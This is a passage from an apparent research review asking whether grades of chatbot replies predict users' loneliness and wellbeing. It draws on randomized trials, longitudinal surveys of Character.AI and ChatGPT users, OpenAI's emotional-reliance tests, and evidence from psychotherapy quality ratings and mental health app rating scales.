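### Uneven dropout

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but they can become different if different people leave each one, which researchers call differential attrition. In the ChatGPT trial, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The one-day group lost more people even though the two-week group had the harder task, perhaps because the one-day group finished its task after a day and had much less money at stake.

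This could have produced some of the apparent benefit. If the people who left the one-day group tended to have busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the original group, and the two-week group would look better by comparison even if the break had done nothing. If the people who left the one-day group were mainly those having a hard time, the trial would have understated the benefit.

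Zhao and colleagues' main model uses all the surveys that people completed before dropping out. This corrects for dropout to the extent that earlier answers and background predict it, but not for causes that no survey recorded. A second analysis, which gave more weight to people likely to drop out, produced similar results.

A stricter check is to calculate Lee bounds, as Fréget and colleagues planned to do in the French trial. In the ChatGPT trial, about 36 people who stayed in the two-week group would have left if assigned to the one-day group. Nobody can tell which 36 they were, so the method removes either the 36 whose loneliness fell most or the 36 whose loneliness fell least, and recalculates the effect in each case.

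By a rough calculation that again assumes loneliness is as stable as it was in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the effect of the break would then lie between a fall of 0.22 SD and a rise of 0.02 SD. The unfavourable end is very unlikely, because it requires all 36 of those people to be among those who improved most. But a bias of only 0.01 SD would make the result statistically insignificant, and dropout could easily cause that much bias.

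Dropout was more balanced in the Replika trial, where 12 people left the chatbot group and 16 left the word game group. Fréget and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the groups in a 1,000-person pilot.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a friend

In the ChatGPT trial, 84.4% of participants said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. So if using ChatGPT made these people lonelier, it was probably not because they treated it as a friend.

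Zhao and colleagues suggest that getting practical help from ChatGPT displaces contact with people. Someone who might once have called their father for his stew recipe, and ended up talking about other things, now asks ChatGPT instead. Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues.

Scoring the reply can't measure this harm. The recipe might be excellent and deserve full marks. OpenAI's emotional reliance standard would not apply, because the user showed no attachment. Better answers could make the problem worse, since a more reliable chatbot leaves people with fewer reasons to ask anyone else. A standard could reward replies for suggesting a friend who might know, but most users would find this annoying, and the grader can't see whether such a friend exists.

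The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, people explicitly mentioned turning to others for something they would otherwise have got from AI in 7.7% of answers. In another 9.2%, they credited more free time or fewer distractions, which might also follow from giving up any app. In 42.3%, they reported little or no change.

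The trial found no sign that AI gave people more time for friends by speeding up their work, since people without AI worked about as long as people with it.

### Why the results differ

The table gives the smallest difference in loneliness that each trial had about an 80% chance of detecting. The French trial's figure comes from its plan, and the others are rough calculations.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Effect of chatbot use on loneliness | Smallest detectable difference |
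|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues, 28 days | French adults, 12,365 | Life as usual | Higher | 0.06 SD |
| UBC, 14 days | New students, 296 | A classmate, or one sentence a day | Higher than with a classmate, same as with a journal | 0.2 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano, 21 days | Online panel, 183 | Word games | No significant difference | 0.45 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues, 14 days | ChatGPT users, 625 | Two weeks without AI | Higher by 0.10 SD | 0.13 SD |

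The results differ mostly because the trials differ in size. If using a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.10 SD, the large French trial would probably detect it and the Replika trial miss it. All four results are therefore compatible with a small harmful effect. They don't fit well with chatbots substantially reducing ordinary people's loneliness over a few weeks, since the French trial would almost certainly have detected that.

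What a trial can detect also depends on its comparison group. A trial that compares ten minutes of Replika with ten minutes of Wordle can show whether Replika is better or worse than another solitary activity, but not whether it harms people by taking time away from others, because Wordle takes just as much. The French and American trials compared chatbot use with people's ordinary lives, which include friends and colleagues, and both found that use was harmful.

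Even so, they may have found different harms. In the French trial, the daily conversations took too little time to explain why people ate dinner alone more often. It seems more likely that the conversations changed people's mood, or that people felt less need to see anyone after confiding in an AI. The ChatGPT users, by contrast, had given up a long-standing practical habit.

None of the trials focused on people with very little company. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC trial, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults, who have fewer chances to meet people than students do. In a New York pilot that Osmonbekov mentions, nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. We would need a randomized comparison to tell how much of that decline was due to the chatbot.

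### How much better replies could help

These trials suggest a limit on how much a company could reduce loneliness by improving its chatbot's replies. If giving up AI assistants altogether lowers loneliness by about 0.10 SD, then a new response policy could lower it by at most that much by removing harm. To lower it further, the chatbot would have to leave people less lonely than having no chatbot at all. A policy that removed a tenth of the harm would lower loneliness by 0.01 SD, and a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to detect that, even after adjusting for starting loneliness.

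The ChatGPT trial gives some reason to doubt that combining a response grade with minutes of use in a surrogate index would fix the grade's problems as a surrogate for wellbeing. People who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from the break, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. If that is right, what matters is how used someone has become to asking a chatbot instead of a person, and daily minutes would measure that poorly. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates would make any link between daily use and benefit harder to find.

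The 0.10 SD limit applies to typical users. At the rate OpenAI estimates, about one user in a group of 625 would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. The ChatGPT trial may have included fewer such users, because it accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

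## Observation of users over months

The longest trials that randomly assigned people to chatbots lasted four weeks. If chatbots harm people by gradually replacing friends, four weeks may be too short to show this harm. Other studies have followed users for three months to a year, but participants chose whether and how much to use a chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether chatbot use made people lonely or loneliness led them to use chatbots.

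### Most heavy users are not emotional users

Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and focused mainly on heavy users of its voice mode. Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on any day joined this group, and the researchers tracked them for the rest of the three-month study.

About 6,000 of these people had more than 80% of their conversations in English. Most of them triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Harm confined to these people would barely change the average over all users.

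Phang and colleagues also drew a trend line through the daily share of emotional conversations for each person who used ChatGPT on at least 14 days. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. This is some evidence that heavy use doesn't usually grow into attachment. However, people entered the group on one of their heaviest days, so their use would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rising lines came from the model's behavior or from events in people's lives.

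The study provides little evidence about whether anyone became lonelier. The researchers surveyed users only once and asked mostly about how they saw ChatGPT. Only about 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations to classify.

### A year of surveys

*Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes an online survey of nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74. Those who had personal conversations with an AI at least once a week were lonelier and more isolated than those who never did. Because the researchers asked each person only once, the survey can't show whether the loneliness and isolation came before or after the AI conversations.

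Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 people from the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times, at four-month intervals. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 26% to 30% of participants in each survey had recently used a chatbot socially, for example for company or for advice on life decisions.

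The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did feeling less connected predict more chatbot use later? | Did more chatbot use predict feeling less connected later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that the broader measure captures a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, which a chatbot is unlikely to change in a few months. That is plausible, since scores on loneliness scales also barely change over a month. But the evidence of harm then depends on a single question, and testing two outcomes raises the chance that one will show an effect by luck. Folk and Dunn call the analyses exploratory and urge caution. The finding that lonely people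 turn to chatbots is firmer because it held on both measures.

The surveys also asked about events that might have caused both loneliness and chatbot use, such as a move or a breakup. People felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the results. A slower change, such as worsening depression, could still explain them. Fewer than half of the participants, 979 people, completed all four surveys.

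### Character.AI users, once and a year later

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the basis for Stanford's report on Character.AI users. *Nature Human Behaviour* later published the paper. Of the 1,131 people surveyed, 237 also donated their chat logs, which contained nearly 465,000 messages.

People who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots scored 0.48 points lower on wellbeing than other users, a third of a standard deviation by a rough calculation. More intense use of any kind was associated with higher wellbeing (0.27 points for each standard deviation of intensity), but this association disappeared in the analysis of chat logs.

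The paper's figures suggest that intense use went with higher wellbeing at every level of social contact, and that the link was stronger for people with smaller networks. Stanford's article said instead that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with few close friends and relatives. Calculating from the published coefficients, an extra SD of intensity went with 0.36 more points of wellbeing for someone whose network was 1 SD smaller than average, and 0.14 more for someone whose network was 1 SD larger. Companionship use went with lower wellbeing by about the same amount whether people had many friends or few. These figures are also correlations, but they don't support the idea that chatbots do the most harm to isolated people.

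The chat logs also give reason to doubt users' self-reports. Only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 92.9% of those who shared logs had at least one companionship conversation. A grade that covers only the attachment users declare would leave out many of these conversations.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intense users tended to remain so (a coefficient of 0.43), and they later used the chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and told the chatbots more personal things (0.28).

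How much people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, after adjusting for starting wellbeing and later use (−0.03, p = 0.51). An indirect link through continued use was statistically significant but very small (−0.02 to −0.03).

The abstract overstates the result by attributing these links mainly to less time with people in person. At follow-up, each SD of intensity was associated with 0.17 SD less time with people, which was associated with lower wellbeing. The product of these two associations accounts for about −0.02 of the association between use and wellbeing, leaving −0.06 unexplained. The unexplained part was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show it is zero. The researchers also measured time with people only at follow-up, so participants who saw few people may already have done so before the study began.

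Chatbot use can also lead people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to go on to have the real conversation than people who used the AI for something unrelated.

Dropout was a serious problem. 63% of the Character.AI users did not return, mainly because most of the original participants had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. But people with higher wellbeing and people who used the chatbots more intensely were also less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating each person's chance of returning, but this method can't correct for anything they didn't measure. If the heaviest users who dropped out were doing especially badly or especially well, the study would have missed it.

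### Why grades don't add up

None of these researchers graded the chatbot's replies. To do so over a year, they would have to combine hundreds or thousands of grades for each user into a single number.

Adding the grades together assumes that each good reply helps equally whenever it comes, and that the benefit lasts. In De Freitas's week-long experiment, the relief from loneliness was gone by the next day. If both assumptions had held, the seven daily falls in loneliness would have added up to 41 points out of 100, more than the 36.6 points the average participant had to lose.

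Replies also affect what the user says next and how soon they come back. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested one companion app with five invented users and found that harm mostly came from warm, supportive replies that mirrored the user's feelings, not from hostile ones. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed real transcripts from GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika over weeks of use and concluded that researchers cannot assess safety from individual responses alone.

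In a hypothetical example, a woman who has just moved to a new city talks to a chatbot for three months, and a grader scores each reply out of 10, with 7 as the pass mark.

| Week | What she writes about | Gist of the reply | Grade | Minutes a day | Evenings a week with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is nervous about a colleague's party | Go for an hour and see how it feels | 9 | 10 | 3 |
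| 3 | She is tired and wants to skip the pub quiz | Resting is fine, and you could tell them you'll come next time | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | She argued with her sister on the phone | That sounds painful, and you could call her when you're both calmer | 8 | 35 | 1 |
| 9 | She wants a film for Saturday night | Three good suggestions | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 | She has come to enjoy her quiet evenings | Glad to hear it, and a friend might enjoy one too | 8 | 60 | 0 |

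Every reply passes, and most mention other people, but the user has gone from spending three evenings a week with people to spending none. A grader who reads one conversation at a time has no reason to mark any reply down, though a friend who had heard all this would probably have mentioned the change by week 6.

### Four ways to combine the grades

Now suppose a second user has the same five conversations in reverse order. He starts out using the chatbot for an hour a day and having no company, and ends up using it for ten minutes a day and having a party to go to. A good way of combining the grades should distinguish between these two users.

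Both have an average grade of 8.4. Averages also barely reflect rare disasters, because one terrible reply in 500 lowers the pass rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

Taking the worst reply gives 8 for both. This method suits harms that a single reply can do, such as encouraging someone to hurt themselves, but it penalizes long use. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being bad, someone who receives 100 replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad one. Phang and colleagues noted a similar bias in their classifiers, since flagging a whole conversation for any one message produces more false alarms in long conversations.

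The two users also have the same total exposure, meaning all the time they have spent with the chatbot. Exposure might still be worth recording, since people who chose to use ChatGPT more in the MIT and OpenAI trial did worse. But it's unclear how to measure it, since the benefit of giving up AI assistants depended on how long people had held an account, not on their daily minutes. An hour a day of Spanish practice presumably also affects people differently from an hour a day of company.

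The two users differ only in the order of events. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four typical patterns in their simulated conversations: concern about the chatbot's behaviour stayed low, built up gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. A conversation that is recovering could easily have the same average level of concern as one that is getting worse.

Tracking the order of the grades wouldn't help, though, because the grades show no trend in either case. The warning signs are in what the woman writes and how long she spends chatting. A grader would have to read her messages over several weeks and guess at her life from passing remarks. Some of those guesses would be wrong. Her friends might be away for the summer, or she might prefer her quiet evenings, and even if she is withdrawing, the chatbot may not be the cause.

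### How grades hold up in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

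Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. It based this on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and gave no such estimate for emotional reliance.

OpenAI's emotional reliance tests do include long conversations. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its default model's score on these tests fell from 0.986 to 0.945 with the release of GPT-5.1 Instant. This means the failure rate roughly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%, on cases chosen to be hard. Early live measurements also pointed to a decline, but with low statistical confidence.

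These tests scored only the last reply in conversations that OpenAI had seeded with bad replies from older models. They therefore measure how well a model behaves when it joins a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not how the conversation would have gone if the model had written every reply. The newer tests with simulated users do measure this. However, OpenAI reports their results as the share of replies that comply with policy, and this average can hide a single disastrous reply.

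OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how danger can build up across separate conversations that each look harmless. ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

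OpenAI has so far limited this work to suicide, self-harm and violence. Its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra also describes tests, again for self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the danger. Such tests are arguably more important for gradual withdrawal from other people, because there may never be one message that reveals it. A company could extend the notes to cover withdrawal, but many users would object to a chatbot that recorded how often they saw their friends.

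### Joining the grades to surveys

Researchers would need graded conversations and repeated surveys from the same people to find out which way of combining grades predicts how people fare. Phang and colleagues had three months of conversations but only one survey, while Folk and Dunn had four surveys and no conversations. Zhang and colleagues had chat logs and a single survey, and their follow-up relied on self-reported use. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) came closer to this design, because its participants talked to the same chatbot once a week for a month and answered questions after each session, but many companion users have far more sessions than that in a single week.

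The MIT and OpenAI trial might be enough for a first attempt. It produced 31,857 conversations from 981 people, who also answered questionnaires and agreed to let the researchers analyse their individual data. OpenAI could run its emotional reliance grader on those transcripts. But at the rate OpenAI estimates for its users generally, only one or two of the 981 would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. A random sample would need about 670,000 users to include 1,000 such people, so a study designed for this purpose would have to recruit them specifically, with their consent.

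With such a dataset, researchers could check whether someone sees more of their friends after a month of better-graded replies than after a month of worse ones. Because this compares people with themselves, lasting differences between them, such as personality or number of relatives, could not explain the result. Researchers could also test how well the average grade, the worst reply, total exposure and the order of events each predict the same outcomes. They would need to keep surveying people who stopped using the chatbot, as Zhang and colleagues did with 108 of their participants, because some people quit when their lives improve and others move to a different app.

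Even observing users over months would not show whether the replies caused the outcomes, because people whose lives are getting worse may write messages that are harder to answer well.

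## Whether quality ratings of therapists and mental health apps predict patient outcomes

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have had experts score recordings of therapy sessions, then checked whether patients do better when their therapist scores well. Reviewers also score the quality of mental health apps, but they have seldom compared the scores with users' outcomes.

### Scoring therapists

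Experts usually score therapists on adherence, which is how closely they follow the methods in the treatment manual, and competence, which is how skilfully they use those methods. A therapist who asks a patient to list negative thoughts may be following the manual, but insisting on the list while the patient is crying about a death in the family is poor practice.

OpenAI's compliance rate resembles an adherence score because the automated grader checks replies against a written guide. The clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable were probably rating something closer to competence.

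Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies and found that neither adherence scores nor competence scores predicted patient outcomes. The average correlations with outcomes, 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, did not differ significantly from zero. One explanation, they wrote, is that adherence and competence do little to change symptoms. But they advised caution about the averages because results varied so much between studies.

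Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, updated the analysis with 62 studies. Adherence still didn't predict outcomes (0.06), but competence did, weakly (0.17). They suggest that newer studies measure both qualities better than early ones, in which some researchers only counted how often a therapist used a technique.

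Most of these studies analyzed patients as unrelated cases, although one therapist may have treated a dozen of them. Some therapists get better results for reasons that a competence scale may not cover, such as how they relate to people. In the seven studies that accounted for differences between therapists, the correlation between competence and outcome was 0.03. Those studies had 517 patients, and the plausible range was −0.15 to 0.21, so the association may disappear after this adjustment, or the studies may have been too small to detect it.

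Competence seems to predict outcomes best when therapists use a specific technique for a specific problem. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a meta-analysis of cognitive behavioural therapy that found a correlation of 0.38 between competence and outcomes for depression. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) found a strong link using a scale written for that treatment, with different people rating the therapists and the patients' progress. In addiction treatment, however, Power and colleagues found that higher competence scores went with worse outcomes. A general chatbot has no agreed technique for talking to a lonely person, so the weaker correlations are probably a better guide to how well its grades predict outcomes.

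Results for children are no stronger. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found a correlation of about 0.10 between therapists' adherence to the treatment and patient outcomes, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in outcomes between patients.

### Scoring the relationship

The therapeutic alliance predicts patient outcomes better. It is how well patient and therapist work together, including whether they agree on goals and methods and trust each other. Patients usually rate it themselves, using statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

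*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. The correlation was almost the same for internet therapy. The table compares this with the results for adherence and competence. Its last column gives rough calculations that assume scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, and a value of 50% would mean that the score was useless.

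| What raters scored | Review | Correlation with outcome | Chance that a patient with an above-average score has an above-average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 51% |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 0.06 | 52% |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 55% |
| Competence, allowing for differences between therapists | Power and colleagues | 0.03 | 51% |
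| Alliance, overall | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.28 | 59% |
| Alliance, patients' ratings | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.25 | 58% |
| Alliance, observers' ratings | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.22 | 57% |

Outside observers' ratings of the alliance between therapist and patient predicted outcomes almost as well as patients' own ratings, so what people rate seems to matter more than who rates it. People who grade chatbots might therefore learn more by asking whether the user and the chatbot are working towards something the user wants than by checking replies against a policy.

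Flückiger and colleagues point out that an observer can identify a single empathic response but can't label any single response as the therapeutic alliance, which develops over a whole course of therapy. Grades of individual replies are therefore poorly suited to measuring the alliance, the quality that best predicts outcomes in psychotherapy.

Nobody has shown by experiment that a better alliance causes recovery. Flückiger and colleagues consider such an experiment impossible because researchers can't ethically assign patients to a therapist they will get on badly with. Researchers can run a similar experiment with chatbots. In the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions made people feel more understood without changing their emotional health. The participants weren't patients, and feeling understood is only part of an alliance. Still, the result is a reason not to read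 the 0.28 as the benefit of making a chatbot warmer.

### Why the scores predict so little

Therapists in trials tend to do work of similar quality because researchers train and supervise them. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of young people with anxiety disorders, every therapist scored above the minimum for adequate work. A study like this can't show how inadequate therapy affects patients.

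If competence and outcome correlate at 0.30 in ordinary clinics, and a trial's training and supervision halve the spread of competence, the correlation in the trial would be about 0.16. Because trials can narrow the spread in this way, Power and colleagues suspect that the link may be stronger in routine care.

Grades would also vary little for a chatbot that nearly always passes. The SD of a pass-or-fail score is 0.50 when half of all replies pass, but only 0.17 when 97% pass. Researchers who followed the chatbot's users might find almost no link between grades and outcomes even if failed replies did real harm. They could avoid this by comparing the chatbot with an older one that failed often.

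Differences in quality may also matter mainly at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues in which outcomes did not improve steadily with competence, but the most competent 10% of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. If chatbots are similar, a grade could help find terrible replies even if it couldn't tell good ones from very good ones.

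Therapists also adjust to their patients, which can hide a real benefit. Suppose each extra point of competence lowers a patient's depression score by one point, and therapists put more effort into difficult patients and score one point higher on competence with them. If those patients would otherwise have ended up one point more depressed than the rest, both groups finish with the same depression score. The correlation between competence and outcome is then zero even though competence helps.

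A cooperative patient can also make a therapist look more skilled. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that raters need several sessions to score competence reliably, because a therapist's behaviour can vary with the patient and the session. Researchers can avoid differences between patients by having every therapist treat the same actor in a role-play. Simulated users in chatbot tests serve the same purpose, but researchers can't follow simulated users to see whether they get better.

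A chatbot's grades, like a therapist's, may not reflect a real benefit to users. If developers train the chatbot to take the most care with users who sound lonely, the loneliest people will get its best replies.

Patients may also rate their therapist highly because they are already feeling better. In Flückiger and colleagues' analysis, the alliance correlated with outcome at 0.22 when researchers measured it in the first five sessions and at 0.30 when they measured it near the end of treatment. Some of that rise probably reflects gratitude from patients who had already improved.

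But improvement before the rating is unlikely to explain the whole association. Correlations adjusted for factors such as how ill patients were at the start did not differ significantly from unadjusted ones. Several studies that measured the alliance at every session also found that when it improved, the patient's symptoms tended to improve afterwards. The competence results are more open to this objection, because when a study had scored competence several times, Power and colleagues used the score closest to the end of therapy, which a patient's earlier improvement is most likely to have affected.

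All of these correlations are at the individual level. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* comes closer to trial-level evidence, because it compares humanistic therapy with other therapies across many studies and tests whether therapists' adherence changed the result. It found no sign that adherence did. This is weak evidence about chatbots, since a new response policy may change replies far more than one trained therapist differs from another.

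### Scoring mental health apps

*Mobile App Rating Scale* (Stoyanov, Hides and colleagues, 2015) introduced the most widely used scale for health apps, known as MARS, as an alternative to star ratings. A trained reviewer tries the app and scores 19 items from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent). The items cover how engaging the app is, how well it works, how it looks, and the quality of its information. The overall score is the average of these four parts.

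An app can score well on the Mobile Application Rating Scale (MARS) without helping anyone, because only one item on the scale covers whether researchers have tested the app. *Validation of the Mobile Application Rating Scale (MARS)* (Terhorst, Philippi et al., 2020) collected ratings of 1,299 apps and found that 94.8% had no evidence from such tests.

Terhorst and colleagues showed that reviewers' MARS scores largely agreed (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect). MARS totals also correlated at 0.91 with totals on another scale, Enlight, for 120 apps scored on both. As with chatbot graders, agreement was easier to establish than prediction, and Terhorst and colleagues left to future studies whether MARS scores predict anything about users.

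At least three studies have compared expert scores with how long people use an app or website. *User Experience, Engagement, and Popularity in Mental Health Apps* (Kaveladze, Wasil and colleagues, 2022) matched MARS scores for 56 apps with commercial data on use. Apps with higher scores tended to have more downloads (a rank correlation of 0.41) and more revenue (0.30). But the scores had no significant association with the share of people still opening the app after one, seven or 30 days.

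Baumel and Kane (2018), in *Examining Predictors of Real-World User Engagement with Self-Guided eHealth Interventions*, got more encouraging results with Enlight, which also covers whether a program helps people change their behaviour and seems supportive. Across 52 apps, supportiveness scores correlated at 0.51 with time spent in the app and at 0.31 with the share of people still using it after 30 days. Ease-of-use scores predicted neither. An earlier study by Baumel and a colleague found similar links for 30 websites.

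The two scales' results may differ because Enlight has more questions about how a program treats its users. Some of Baumel and Kane's weaker results are also doubtful because their published p-values match one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily than the usual two-sided tests. In a two-sided test, the link between an app's visual design and 30-day use (0.25) would not be significant, though the links for supportiveness would be.

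Star ratings from ordinary users have been a poor guide to app quality and continued use. In Kaveladze and colleagues' data, they had no significant association with MARS scores. Baumel and Kane found that stars predicted time spent in an app (0.36) but not continued use a month later. *Mental Health Mobile Apps in the French App Store* compared 12 apps and found that users rated them generously. One app had 4.8 stars from 3,217 people in Apple's store, while experts gave it 3.2.

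### From app scores to symptoms

None of the three studies measured whether users felt better. Baumel and Kane say that use is not the same as effectiveness. In their data, the strength of the research behind a program did not predict how much people used it.

In *Mobile Application-Based Interventions for Chronic Pain Patients*, Pfeifer, Uddin and colleagues (2020) planned to assess both the quality of pain apps and their effect on patients. They pooled 22 studies and found a small reduction in pain (0.26 SD in the randomized trials). They gave up on rating the same apps with MARS, a quality scale for mobile apps, because only five of the 20 apps were still in an app store and most of those were not freely accessible. Chatbot researchers could easily face the same problem if companies retire models before the outcome data arrive, so they would need to keep the transcripts.

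*Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety*, a meta-analysis, comes closest to a trial-level test. It counted persuasive design features, such as reminders and rewards, in apps tested in randomized trials. Across 17 comparisons, each additional feature an app had over the control condition was associated with a 0.045 SD larger gain in mood. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be between 0.01 and 0.08 SD. Five extra features would then correspond to a gain of about 0.2 SD.

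This is some evidence that researchers can predict an app's benefit from its design. But the researchers counted features without judging their quality, and an app with many features may differ from a simple one in other ways, such as its budget.

The finding also applies poorly to companionship. An app that teaches breathing exercises can only help people who come back and practise, so features that bring them back are likely to be good for them. When the product is company, coming back more often could displace time with other people. Baumel and Kane found that people spent more time in apps that experts considered supportive. People may also spend more time with chatbots that experts consider supportive, as in the invented example of a surrogate paradox.

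App quality scores also fall in a narrow range. *Supporting Mental Health with Apps*, a recent review, reports an average MARS score of 3.69 with an SD of only 0.37. Because the scores are so close together, researchers would need many apps, each with its own trial, to learn whether a higher score means more benefit.

### Chatbots built for treatment

Trials of therapy chatbots have measured symptoms directly. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that writes its own replies, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

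Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group. Participants also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

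The trial is good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can help people with a diagnosis, but it provides little evidence about response grades. Everyone in the treatment group had the same chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether better replies would have reduced symptoms further. Heinz and colleagues don't appear to have scored Therabot's replies and compared the scores with patients' progress. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a National Elf Service commentary on the trial, lists the team's explanations for its success: methods from established therapies, access at any hour, and open-ended conversation. Every Therabot user had all three, so the trial couldn't separate their effects. Being on a waiting list can also be discouraging, which would make any treatment look better by comparison.

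Therabot is also a poor stand-in for ChatGPT. Its users signed up for treatment of a particular condition, and its developers could measure success by whether that condition improved. Heinz and colleagues distinguish it from companion chatbots, which they describe as engaging but not trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) did compare two sets of replies in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. They randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot for two weeks. In one version, a language model wrote some of the replies, and the other followed fixed rules. Both guided people through the same exercises, such as questioning a negative thought.

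The trial had no symptom endpoint, so it can't show whether either version helped. The researchers checked all 2,207 replies that the language model had written against four rules, such as not giving medical advice, and every one passed. One of those replies told a user who had said only that they were hungover that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The researchers called that reply undesirable, so a perfect pass rate didn't mean that every reply was good.

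They also counted how often users confirmed that the chatbot had understood their problem. Users did so 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% with the rules-based one. That is a very large difference between randomized groups for a response-level score.

| Measure | Generative version | Rules-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Users confirmed that it understood their problem | 98% | 69% |
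| Bond with the chatbot at the end (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction at the end (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Sessions over two weeks | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |

Users of the better-scoring version were no more attached or satisfied, and they used it slightly less. Participants could hardly tell which version they had. About two thirds of the generative group guessed correctly, compared with one third of the rules-based group, so if they had only two options, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version.

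The trial was so small that it could have missed a real difference in bond of up to about a third of an SD. Campellone and colleagues, who worked for Woebot's maker when they ran the trial, did not design it to detect differences between the groups. Woebot's replies also came within short, structured exercises, so a misunderstanding could affect users less than in an open conversation with ChatGPT. Even so, the design comes close to what a test of a response grade needs, and it would have been a useful test with several thousand more participants and a questionnaire on symptoms or loneliness.

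## Randomizing response policies in live products

The Woebot trial varied a chatbot's replies among 160 people for two weeks. A company with a popular chatbot could run the same kind of comparison on its own users, with far more people and for far longer. Technology companies already run randomized experiments for other purposes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most last between three days and three months. The experts mainly discussed business outcomes, such as how many people still use the product.

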